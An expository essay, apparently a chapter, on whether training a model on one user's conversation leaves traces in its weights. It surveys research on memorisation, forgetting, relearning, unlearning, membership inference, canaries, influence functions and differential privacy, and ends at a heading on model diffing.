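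Fine-tuning on a task may use very little of the space in the weights. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 addition problems, then compared how many bits it saved on those answers and on unseen ones. Learning to add produces savings on both, while storing the training answers produces extra savings on those alone. After a correction for differences in difficulty, supervised fine-tuning had stored about 193 bits, or a tenth of a bit per problem. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares the rewards of several sampled answers, had stored about 57 bits at the same accuracy. The adapter had learned almost entirely a skill, although storing sums is of little use to a model that can add. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, found that how much models memorised varied greatly between tasks.

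Arbitrary details are a better comparison for a booking number in Ana's chat. Tan and colleagues planted random identifiers of eight digits, each worth 26.4 bits, in a second training set. After supervised fine-tuning with three passes over the data, the adapter held this much of each on average:

| Appearances in the training set | Bits stored, out of 26.4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 |
| 16 | 23.8 |

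GRPO stored nothing, because the model never produced one of these identifiers by chance and so never earned a reward for it.

For a number that appeared once, 4.5 bits improve the odds of guessing it from about 1 in 90 million to 1 in 4 million. The model still could not recite the number, but someone who already had it could see that the model gave it an unusually high probability. Morris and colleagues found something similar with ordinary text. In some of their models, a test for telling training passages from unseen ones scored 0.97, where 0.5 is chance, but prompting them with the first half of a passage never produced the rest.

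### Training an adapter on a user's conversations

In *On the Way to LLM Personalization* (2024), Magister, Metcalf and colleagues made the most direct attempt to put conversations into weights. They had Llama 3 8B reply to 100 human-written prompts and treated each prompt and its reply as a conversation. The same model then wrote open questions ("What did we discuss about ...?") and yes-or-no questions about each conversation, along with the answers. Half asked about neighbouring topics that the conversation had not covered, because without these questions the model learned to say yes to everything.

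The researchers trained a rank-16 adapter on one conversation's questions and answers for ten passes, then moved on to the next conversation without returning to earlier ones. They multiplied the loss on the questions and answers by ten because, with the standard loss, the model learned mostly the fixed instructions around them and was only 41 per cent accurate. For the final test, they held back two questions per conversation, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no.

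| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, which always answered no | 50% |
| Adapter | 81.5% |
| Search over the same questions and answers, adding three to the prompt | 83.5% |
| Search over the original conversations, adding three to the prompt | 86.5% |
| The right conversation in the prompt | 89.5% |

The adapter did well, given that it needed no stored text. It answered only four fewer of the 200 questions correctly than the search that used the same material. However, its score of 81.5 per cent was the best among many variants, and the same method scored 75 per cent without a standing instruction in the prompt. The model never learned some of the conversations, but it retained most of those it did learn. As training went on, it swung between favouring yes and favouring no.

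The test measures recognition of a topic, since each question includes the topic and the model only has to answer yes or no. It gives no evidence that the model could recall what it had discussed without that hint. The adapter also had little to learn about the topics themselves, because the model had generated the replies from its existing knowledge. When a larger model wrote the training questions and answers, accuracy on the questions whose correct answer was yes fell to 30 per cent. Magister and colleagues suggest that when a model is trained on its own text, it may only have to store whether a topic came up. A conversation like Ana's, full of facts that the model could not have learned before, would be a harder test.

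### Local edits and questions that need inference

*User as Engram* (Bojie Li, 2026) compares adapters with a more local way to store facts about a user. The method requires an Engram model, which has a large table of memory rows. At each token, a fixed formula turns the last few tokens into the addresses of some rows, and the model adds the contents of those rows to its computation. To store "my cardiologist is Dr Vasquez", the method changes only the roughly 16 rows that the words before the name point to. The model processes text that doesn't use those rows as it did before.

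Li tested this on 20 invented users with 34 facts each, in a model with 1.22 billion parameters. With a separate adapter for each user, the model recalled 99 per cent of the facts when asked directly, but answered only 6 per cent of questions that required an inference, such as where to go for a heart check-up. The separate adapters also more than tripled the model's loss on unrelated text. With edited rows and one shared adapter that had learned from other users how to reason with such facts, the model recalled 100 per cent of the facts and answered 44 per cent of the inference questions. Averaged over three runs, the inference scores were 7 per cent with separate adapters and 41 per cent with the combined method.

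The per-user adapters were tested without the shared one, so this comparison changes two things at once. The edited rows alone scored 23 per cent on inference questions, so where the facts are stored seems to matter, but much of the gap comes from the extra training in reasoning. The harm also depends on the model, since per-user adapters raised accuracy on inference questions in four larger models that already followed instructions.

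Neither method lets a model reliably combine stored facts. Li stored pairs such as "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex", and the model recalled 99 per cent of the individual facts. It correctly answered 91 per cent of questions that needed both facts when the question ended in the same words as the second fact, but only 13 per cent when it had to make the connection itself, as in "where does my doctor work?"

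The edited rows had mixed results against retrieval from stored notes. When a question used the exact words of the stored fact, retrieval was nearly perfect and the edited rows scored 68 per cent. When questions were reworded, retrieval fell to between 60 and 75 per cent. The edited rows reached 97 per cent on these questions, but only after Li had stored each fact again under every expected rewording.

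Li also reports that the edited rows score higher than retrieval on inference questions once the search covers more than about 100 facts. But the added facts belonged to other users, while each table of edited rows held only one user's 34 facts. A real product would search only Ana's own notes. Even with 1,000 facts to search, retrieval combined with the shared adapter scored 47 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the edited rows.

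### Why the wording of a question matters

An Engram model depends on wording by design, since different words lead to different rows. Ordinary models can have the same problem for another reason. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) ran the classic experiments in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

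In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), models trained on one biography per person, with the facts always in the same order, answered 9.7 per cent of the questions correctly. Models trained on five differently worded versions of each biography, with the sentences shuffled, answered more than 96 per cent correctly. Larger models and longer training did not fix the low score, although the models could recite the single biographies. A model might complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" and still fail to answer "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?"

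Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the cause by training simple readouts on the models' activations. In models trained on varied biographies, they could read most of a person's details from the activations at the name, but in models trained on a single biography per person, the information was spread over the other words. This fits the way an update pairs each correction with a cue. If "Princeton" always follows the same birth date in the same sentence, the cue can include all those words, and a question that supplies only the name matches it poorly. When the text is shuffled and reworded, the name is the only reliable cue.

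Besides paraphrasing, it also helps to include questions and answers in the original training. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in questions and answers about half the people, the models correctly answered 87 per cent of questions about the other half, even when each person had only one biography. Varied biographies for some people also improved the answers about people with only one. A model trained on a great deal of text about celebrities may therefore be better at attaching a fact to an unfamiliar name. But pretraining does not remove the problem. They report that Jiang and colleagues later confirmed the results on Llama-7B, a model already trained on ordinary text.

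If a company trains a model on one transcript of Ana's chat, it risks the same failure that occurred with the single biographies. The model might complete her sentence about the airline but be unable to answer when she asks what happened to her trip. It would have a better chance of answering if the company first turned the chat into many questions and answers, as Magister and colleagues did.

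## How long a trace lasts and whether it keeps its date

If a company trains on Ana's chat in April, the model she talks to in October may have been through several more rounds of training, each of which changes the same weights. Researchers have described catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning through later training, since the late 1980s. They usually measure it by asking the old questions again and counting the wrong answers. But a wrong answer can mean either that the weights no longer contain the information or that they still contain it and the question no longer brings it out.

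Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define exactly what it means for information to be gone from the weights. They take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer and θ the final weights. The information is gone if I(θ; Y) = 0, where I is the mutual information, the average number of bits that can be learned about the answer from the weights. If the true answer had been the other year, the weights would not have been predictably different. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so researchers try to recover the information instead. If they succeed without supplying it themselves, the weights must still have contained it.

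### Facts that vanish from answers but not from weights

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then taught it about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10. They then gave the model one pass over half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100 per cent when they did this early in the second round of training, and to 96 per cent when they did it at the end. The refresher contained none of the answers in the test, so the model must have had them already. But the model had learned these facts over 80,000 steps of pretraining, and a single chat would leave a much weaker trace.

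Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* how training can hide a fact without erasing it. They use a small associative memory that works much like the linear layers described earlier. Each fact has a cue, and all the cues share a component, as the questions "Where was Ana born?" and "Where was Ben born?" do. Because the cues overlap, a correction for one new fact also shifts the output for every old one. If α is the size of the overlap, the output for each old fact shifts by about α times the average correction. These shifts mostly cancel if the new answers come from the whole vocabulary, but if the answers all come from one part of it, the shifts add up and push the output for every old fact towards those answers.

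This common shift hides the old facts but leaves the differences between them almost unchanged. The lasting damage happens more slowly, as each old fact also receives small corrections from new facts with similar cues. These corrections accumulate, as they did for the two events that shared a matrix.

In a transformer trained on invented biographies, recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered while training continued on new facts alone, and then slowly declined. Palit and colleagues attribute the recovery to normalisation, which rescales the model's internal state to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a large shift common to old and new facts leaves little room for the details that distinguish one fact from another. Once the model has learned those details for the new facts, the shift interferes, and training reverses it for all the facts. When the researchers subtracted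 the shift from the model's outputs, recall no longer collapsed, but it still declined slowly.

The same collapse occurred in OLMo 2 1B, a model already trained on ordinary text. Its recall of older facts fell and later recovered when it was fine-tuned on invented people, but never recovered during training on real products whose makers it could not name. Yet removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored recall of most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. This is good evidence that the facts were still in the weights, though it comes from only one pretrained model.

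A model can also recover forgotten material because of the order of its training. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, fine-tuned models on documents repeated in a fixed order. The models began to recover from forgetting a document before they saw it again, and the effect was more robust in larger models.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) gives the best figures for individual facts added by fine-tuning, which are closer to Ana's case. It trained a model on one fact after another and tracked the log-probability of a sentence stating each one. The model later failed every test question about some facts trained through repeated statements, but those facts kept about 69 per cent of their rise in log-probability from training. In failed cases, 68.8 per cent of the model's answers gave the newest fact instead. A model that failed in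 this way on Ana's trip might describe the trip of the last traveller it had learned about. Training on varied examples of each fact produced only three such failures.

The amount that later training erases depends partly on how close the model is to its capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that a model near capacity cannot absorb new information without overwriting old information. In a model with room to spare, a low learning rate reduces forgetting but requires many more steps. Mixing text the model had generated into the new training data nearly eliminated forgetting. This method may do little to preserve Ana's conversation, because the text a model generates is unlikely to include one traveller's story.

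### The relearning test

In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described how people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, an effect he called savings. An investigator can test a model the same way, by training it on the forgotten item again and counting the updates it needs. If it needs fewer than it would for a comparable new item, a trace of the forgotten item remained.

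Deeb and Roger object that relearning time usually lacks a reliable baseline, so a model that relearns a fact in a few steps may have retained it, or the fact may just be easy to learn. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, supplies a baseline by testing each invented fact in Qwen2.5-1.5B under three training conditions. In the first, the training text stated the fact, for example that Myrorak's element is zoridium. In the second, the control, Myrorak and zoridium appeared only in separate sentences. In the third, the text gave Myrorak the wrong element. Every version of the model then trained on the same stream of other new facts, without revisiting the old ones, before Zhou taught it the correct answer.

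The model typically needed 3.7 to 4 updates to learn a new fact, which meant giving the right answer a 90 per cent probability among eight options. It needed about 0.69 fewer updates for facts it had learned before than for the controls, or about 18 per cent fewer than learning from scratch. Earlier training on the question with a wrong answer gave no measurable advantage over the control, so practice with the question alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

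The effect is small, and the forgetting was only partial. Before relearning began, the odds of the correct answer were still about one and a half times as high for learned facts as for controls. The relearning advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this difference, but the adjustment involves some extrapolation. When Zhou tried to force deeper forgetting, the model stopped working properly. However, the benefit in relearning hardly changed over a long stretch of later training, while the gap in the model's answers shrank and then grew again, which suggests that answers are a poor measure of what remains.

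In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) ran the test on speech-recognition models after a much more complete loss. They trained the models on German, then on French. After French training had begun, they paired the part that processes sound with the original German decoder, which produces text. The decoder predicted German hardly better than it did from shuffled audio (25.9 per cent against 25.4). Even so, the models relearned German in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than models trained only on French, and in 12.8 per cent fewer than models that had started with English.

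The advantage depended mainly on the lowest layers, which handle raw features of sound. It shrank most when the researchers replaced those layers with ones from a French-only model. The models had kept a sensitivity to the sounds of German, but there is no evidence that they had kept any particular recording. In the terms used earlier, this is closer to a habit than to gist.

Recovering a trace by relearning also requires the investigator to supply the answer. Someone who suspects that a model once learned about Ana's flight to Lisbon can test how quickly it relearns that fact, but this method can't reveal the flight to someone who knows nothing about it.

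### Recovering facts after deliberate unlearning

Developers sometimes train a model to lose information, such as private details or dangerous knowledge, a process called unlearning. Deeb and Roger tested whether three common unlearning methods remove the information or only hide it. They applied each method to a set of facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. The facts were unrelated, so the model could not infer the remaining fifth from the others.

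For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, the retrained model regained at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining, so most of the information had stayed in the weights. For random birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning, one method still allowed a high rate of recovery, but the other two kept it below 35 per cent. A model that had never seen the birthdays answered up to 31.2 per cent correctly after the same retraining, so retraining revealed little remaining information after those two methods.

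Ana's conversation would also enter the weights through fine-tuning, so the birthdays are the closer comparison. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, although they tried only one dataset of this kind. But they also showed that fine-tuned facts can survive an attempt to remove them. They trained the birthdays into the first half of the model's layers, froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent, but retraining on other birthdays quickly brought it back to 83 per cent.

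Recovering information proves that it was there, but information can remain after a failed attempt because retraining might miss facts hidden separately, each in a different place. If a company trains its model to stop mentioning Ana's trip, the model's failure to mention it afterwards is weak evidence that the trace has gone.

### Telling earlier training from later training

A trace may last without carrying any information about when the event took place. If training only added up fixed corrections to the weights, their order would make no difference to the result. But in real training each correction depends on the earlier ones, so the order can affect the final weights.

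*Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) tested whether that effect is visible in a model's activations. The researchers took 16,000 famous people and replaced their names with random aliases such as "sjdhf", so that the model could not use what it had already learned about them. They divided the aliases into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about each group in turn, with five passes over each. Then they asked the model about the aliases in a form not used in training, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded its activations.

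The researchers averaged the activations for each group and plotted the averages in two dimensions. The six points lay close to a straight line, in the order of training. Four separate runs with different data gave roughly parallel lines. The researchers take this as a sign that the direction already existed in the pretrained model.

They also trained linear probes, because averages can line up even when individual cases overlap too much to tell apart. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of a model's activations to choose between two labels. They trained each probe on 80 per cent of the aliases from two groups and tested it on the rest. In a separate experiment with two training stages, they fine-tuned the model itself to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" with A or B, and tested it on aliases left out of this fine-tuning.

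| Test | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Probe, first group against last | Over 90% |
| Model's own answer, two stages | 79.8% |
| Probe, first group against last, after 30 passes over all the data mixed together | About 63% |
| Probe, stage of one exact training question | About 60% |
| The same, after mixed training | No signal left |

The probes were less accurate on neighbouring groups, especially early ones. Accuracy fell to 50 per cent when the researchers mixed all the data from the start, used a model without fine-tuning or shuffled the labels, as expected if the signal comes from the order of training. They also found the effect in Qwen2.5 models and in an adapter on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where the probes were about 85 per cent accurate. The effect did not require repeated passes over the same examples.

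The signal depends on how much the model trained on a group as well as how recently, so it is not a date. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on one of the earlier groups again, that group moved to the most recent end of the line. Fifteen passes over a group, instead of five, also moved it further in that direction, so an old event that the model trained on heavily could look like a recent one. Groups that the model had never seen lay at the opposite end.

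After the mixed training, the model had seen all six groups equally recently, yet their averages kept the original order. Recency therefore doesn't fully describe the signal. Familiarity is closer, since a name can seem familiar because someone heard it yesterday or because they have heard it many times. Matching the groups on measures of confidence and on the size and spread of the activations left most of the signal intact, so it isn't just the model's confidence.

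The researchers also supplied the labels for the stages by training the model on thousands of aliases with the correct answers. Without such labels, a model might use the signal to tell that one alias came later than another, but it could not connect either alias to April. The researchers do not know whether a model can use the signal without this extra training.

The test on exact training questions is the most relevant to dating a particular interaction. Every alias appeared in both stages, but with different questions, so the probe had to tell which stage a question came from, not just a name. It was right only about 60 per cent of the time, and mixed training removed the signal completely. Ana's chat would be even harder to date if the company had removed her name, because there would be no unique alias to recognise.

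### Training order in a model's text preferences

A model also tends to give slightly higher probabilities to texts it saw later in training, because later examples weaken the effects of earlier ones without entirely removing them. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this palimpsestic memorisation, after parchments on which scribes wrote over erased text.

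They use this to test whether one model derives from another. A developer takes a sample of her training texts, lists them in the order her model was trained on them, and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each. If she shuffled her data before training, an unrelated model's probabilities can match that order only by chance. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, they found a match that an unrelated model would produce at most about once in 100 million tests.

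The order in which a model saw its training data can remain detectable long after. One OLMo model still showed the order of its first pass through the data after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens, though detecting it took 256 million tokens of test text.

An earlier study, *Pythia* (2023), reports that training order has little impact on memorisation. It counted a passage as memorised only if the model continued it word for word. Kuditipudi and colleagues measured small shifts in probability, most of which would probably never change the model's next word, so both findings can be right.

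These shifts are almost useless for dating a single text. The correlation between order and probability was between 0.001 and 0.1, and even a correlation of 0.1 accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in rank. An investigator could not use the probability of Ana's message to work out when the company had trained on it. The test also requires a record of the training order, and a company with a complete record could look up when it had used her chat.

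## Testing whether a particular event caused a trace

A correct answer about Ana's flight would not show that training on her March conversation produced it. The model may have guessed the answer from the wording of her question, read it in a saved note, or learned it from another text, such as a complaint she posted on a public forum.

Even when a model reproduces a long passage word for word, it may not have been trained on that exact passage. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found 50-token passages whose second half a model could reproduce exactly when given the first. They deleted those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40 per cent of them. Some of these had near-duplicates still in the data, and others were predictable, such as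 counting sequences. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the share completed fell to about 1 per cent.

Something similar happens with facts. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences supporting particular facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The first model got roughly 660 of the tested facts right. The second missed 261 of those, so it got more than half of them right without the sentences that seemed to be their source.

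### Counterfactual memorization

To find out what a conversation contributed, an investigator has to compare models trained with it to models trained without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorization of a text x as

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x)] − E[M(A(S′), x)]

Here A is the training procedure, S is a random selection of training data that includes x, and S′ is one that leaves x out. M measures how well the resulting model does on x, for example by the share of tokens it predicts correctly. E is the average over many selections and training runs, which matters because even two models trained on the same data differ by chance.

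Imagine 200 models, half trained with Ana's conversation and half without. An investigator asks each one about the stranded traveller. The figures below are invented:

| Detail | Correct answers from 100 models trained with the chat | Correct answers from 100 models trained without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The airline cancelled the flight | 82 | 80 | 0.02 |
| The destination was Lisbon | 35 | 5 | 0.30 |
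| The six-character booking code | 60 | 0 | 0.60 |

The models get the cancellation right most often, but nearly all of them would have done so anyway, and a difference of 2 in 100 could easily be chance. The booking code is one of about 2.2 billion combinations of letters and digits, so a model has practically no chance of producing it by chance. If a model outputs the code, that is strong evidence that the training data included a record containing it.

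A score near zero means only that any difference in the weights had no measurable effect on that answer, so the event may still have left a trace. The score can also be low because the data contain more than one record of the event. If the company trained on both Ana's transcript and a reviewer's summary of it, leaving out only the transcript would change little. To test the event, the investigator has to leave out every record of it.

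Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues trained 400 models for each of three collections of text, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. About 100 models trained on any given document and about 300 did not, so the researchers could score every document in a collection with the same 400 models. Stock-market notices written from a template scored about 0.04, a news report about a student's suspension 0.28, and an announcement in capital letters 0.65. Borrowing a distinction from psychology, the researchers wanted models to have semantic memory, meaning general knowledge, but not episodic memory, meaning the contents of individual events.

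Their models had only 112 million parameters. Nobody will train hundreds of copies of a leading commercial model to test one conversation. A company could more easily repeat a short fine-tune or retrain an adapter with and without Ana's chat. Most other methods try to estimate the result of that comparison without retraining.

### Planted random strings

An investigator who controls some of the training data can plant a canary, a code drawn at random from a fixed set, in a training text. After training, she ranks all the codes in the set by the probability the model assigns to them. If the model was not trained on the chosen code, that code is no more likely to rank high than any other.

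Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) prove in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the chance of a false alarm is then at most k/N, where N is the number of possible codes and k is the lowest rank the investigator accepts as evidence. If she decides in advance to accept only the top five of 10,000 codes, the chance is at most 0.05 per cent. The proof requires that she chose the code at random and that it didn't influence any other training text.

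Researchers often report the result as exposure, log₂ N − log₂ r, where N is the number of possible codes and r is the rank of the true code. With 10,000 codes, fifth place gives an exposure of about 11 bits, and first place gives the maximum of 13.3. The test can work with as few as two possible codes. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) describes a test that adds a random label, A or B, to each patient's record and checks whether the model systematically favours the assigned labels. A positive result shows that the model has kept an arbitrary association with individual patients, but not that anyone could extract their medical histories.

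Tests with planted strings give sound evidence about those strings, but the results are hard to generalise to ordinary text. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on bank customers' requests and planted four-digit codes that the model had to include in its replies. When the customer's message also contained the code, median exposure stayed below 1.2 bits even after 64 appearances. When the researchers blanked out the code in the message, median exposure reached the maximum within 16 appearances. When the message contains the code, the model learns to copy it and has little need to store it. When the researchers put a different code in the message, the model copied that one every time.

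If the assistant repeats the booking code from Ana's message, training on the reply may leave almost no recoverable trace of the code. But if a privacy filter removes the code from her message and misses it in the reply, the company will recreate the conditions that produced the strongest memorization.

Exposure also depends on when a code appears in training and on how often the other planted codes appear. With a constant learning rate, moving eight appearances of a code from the first fifth of training to the last raised median exposure from 3.7 to the maximum. With a learning rate that fell during training, the same move lowered it from 8.8 to 1.3. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when every planted code appeared four times, but reached the maximum when Schwarzschild and colleagues mixed them with codes planted at other frequencies.

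The choice of measurement can also change the conclusion. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) examined a model with an adapter, using a test that averaged the loss over the first 20 tokens. In one case, the test missed damage to the end of a code because the last piece was at position 23. In another, it detected a change that was almost entirely in the words before the code.

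Researchers can plant more realistic text instead. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) added book passages, biographies and dialogues to the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They randomly chose how many times each text would appear, from zero to 256, and used the texts that never appeared for comparison. Models memorized a text better when it made up a larger share of the training data, and could forget it if it appeared only early in training. A model would therefore be less likely to remember a single chat among millions, especially if training continued for months afterward.

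### Membership inference

Ana's real conversation contains no planted code, so an investigator has to work with its ordinary words. Membership inference tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. The investigator needs the text and the model's loss on it, which she turns into a score. If the score passes a chosen threshold, she classifies the text as part of the training data.

The simplest membership inference attacks treat a low loss on a message as a sign that the model was trained on it, but a predictable message has a low loss either way. Stronger attacks use reference models, some trained with the message and some without, and check which group the target model resembles more closely. They make the same comparison as counterfactual memorization, but use it to infer whether one model's training data included the message.

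Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to test one of the strongest attacks. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random training example scores higher than a random example the model wasn't trained on, which is 0.5 for guessing. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. After one pass over an amount of data suited to each model's size, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and was 0.553 for the largest model. Repeating the data made the attack more successful. For one model, ten passes raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797.

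In one experiment, 713 of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores had been in the training data. Half of all the candidate texts had been in it, so a random choice of 1,000 would have included about 500 of them. In practice, an investigator may test texts that are much less likely to have been used. If only one candidate in 100 had been in the training data, the same error rates would mean that about 98 per cent of the flagged texts were false alarms.

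Hayes and colleagues also could not extract any of the 713 members with a meaningful probability. Extracting even the easiest one would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success. These traces were recoverable only in the weak sense that they gave a clue about membership, and nobody could have expected the model to reproduce the text.

Fine-tuned models are more vulnerable. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) attributes this to their smaller datasets and repeated passes over them, and notes that adapters may reduce memorization. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how much further training could still reduce the loss on a text, which is little if the model has already trained on it thoroughly. It does this by adding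 suitable examples to the prompt, without training the model again. Ana's conversation would probably enter through fine-tuning, but a single pass over millions of chats might resemble pretraining more than the small fine-tunes in which these attacks do well.

According to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026), an outside investigator with access to only one deployed model cannot train the reference models that the strongest attacks need. Some earlier studies reported an AUC of around 0.8 without reference models, but they compared texts from before the model's training cutoff with texts written later. An attack can separate those by topic or date without detecting any memorization.

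Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that membership inference on ordinary text can never prove that a commercial model trained on it, because an outsider cannot calculate the false-alarm rate. In their example, J.K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because the name appears all over the web. The same problem would arise if Ana posted about her flight or a newspaper reported the cancellation.

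I think this argument holds for outsiders, but not for the company, which has its own data and can repeat the training without her chat. Even then, a positive result would show only that a record of the chat was in the training data, since a record of an invented chat could produce the same result.

### Influence functions

Influence functions work backwards from an answer to the training texts that may have caused it. The investigator needs the model's weights, the training data and the answer, such as the assistant's statement about Lisbon. Each training text receives a score that estimates how much the loss on that answer would rise if the company left the text out and trained again. For a training text z and an answer z′, the score is

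I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The two ∇L terms are the gradients of the loss on the answer, z′, and on the training text, z. H is the Hessian, a table of how the gradient changes as the weights change. Without H, the score is the dot product of the two gradients, which is positive if a small training step on z would also make z′ more probable.

For one token in one linear layer, each gradient has the form g xᵀ, as described earlier, and the dot product of two such gradients is (g · g′)(x · x′). A training text therefore scores high if both its cue and its correction resemble those of the answer. A text about another traveller's cancelled flight to Lisbon could score almost as high as the text about Ana's, or higher.

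The formula is an approximation. It assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which large models rarely reach, and that removing one text would move the weights only slightly. Calculating H exactly is also impossible for a large model, because H has an entry for every pair of weights.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations on facts that a model answered correctly only if its training data included the supporting sentences, so they knew which sentences the methods should find. At most 35 per cent of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, and 26 per cent did for the model trained on Wikipedia. One method mostly returned sentences that named just one part, such as Paris but not France. Such sentences can contribute to an answer, but they do not record the fact. The methods did better on some grammatical patterns, reaching 86 per cent for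 one. The researchers used small models and only one random seed, so the figures may differ for larger models.

Influence estimates can also be unreliable for fine-tuned models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which studies supervised fine-tuning, cites several findings that these estimates can correspond weakly to what happens when researchers remove or reweight the data. A high score for Ana's chat would therefore be a reason to retrain without it, but not a substitute for doing so. Researchers can also test for a cause by removing the change in activations that fine-tuning produced, but this tests the effect of the whole fine-tune rather than of one conversation.

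### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a trained model. Let D be a dataset that includes Ana's conversation, and let D′ be the same dataset without it. Because training involves random choices, each dataset could produce many different models. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible models,

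Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. S could be the set of models that pass a membership test for Ana's chat, or the set that state her booking code. The smaller ε is, the closer the two probabilities must be, and δ allows a small extra difference between them.

The usual method shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, adds up the gradients, and then adds random noise before updating the weights. The shortening limits how far any single example can move the weights, and the noise hides much of that movement.

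Suppose that ε = 1 and δ = 0, and that before seeing the model an investigator thinks it equally likely that the data included or excluded Ana's chat. Anything the investigator observes about the model is at most e (about 2.72) times as probable if the chat was included as if it was excluded. The investigator's odds that it was included can therefore rise from 1:1 to at most 2.72:1, a probability of 2.72/3.72, or about 73 per cent. No present or future attack that uses the model alone can exceed this limit.

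The same inequality limits what the model can output. If a model trained without Ana's chat had a 1 in 2.2 billion chance of producing her booking code, a model trained with it would have at most about a 1 in 800 million chance. The model could still output that her flight was cancelled, because it can produce that without her data.

The protection depends on what counts as one record. Protection for one example limits the effect of adding or removing a single training text. If Ana has 40 conversations in the data, the general limit for removing all of them, with δ = 0, is e^(40ε) instead of e^ε, which is no useful protection at ε = 1. Protection for one user limits the combined effect of everything she contributed, so it is a much stronger guarantee for the same ε.

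VaultGemma, an openly released Google model with 1 billion parameters, was trained with a privacy guarantee for individual sequences. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, report ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If we ignore the tiny δ, someone who starts out 50 per cent confident that a sequence was in the training data could become at most 88 per cent confident by examining the model. A long document can span several sequences, and training could sample a document up to seven times. The guarantee treats each resulting sequence as a separate record, so it is weaker for a whole document, and weaker still for someone who wrote many.

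The researchers also gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and compared its continuations with the next 50. They found no exact or close matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model they tested showed some memorization. The protection also made the model less capable. VaultGemma scored 11 per cent on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, while a Gemma 3 model of the same size without the protection scored 40 per cent.

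The guarantee covers only VaultGemma's original training. If a company later fine-tuned the model on Ana's conversation by ordinary methods, the guarantee would not limit the trace her conversation left.

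## Reading unknown training content from a changed model

Planted codes, membership inference and influence functions all start from something the investigator already has, such as Ana's message or an answer about Lisbon. An investigator who has only the models from before and after a fine-tune has a harder task, because she must work out what the new training was about by comparing them. Researchers call this model diffing.

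### The Activation Difference Lens

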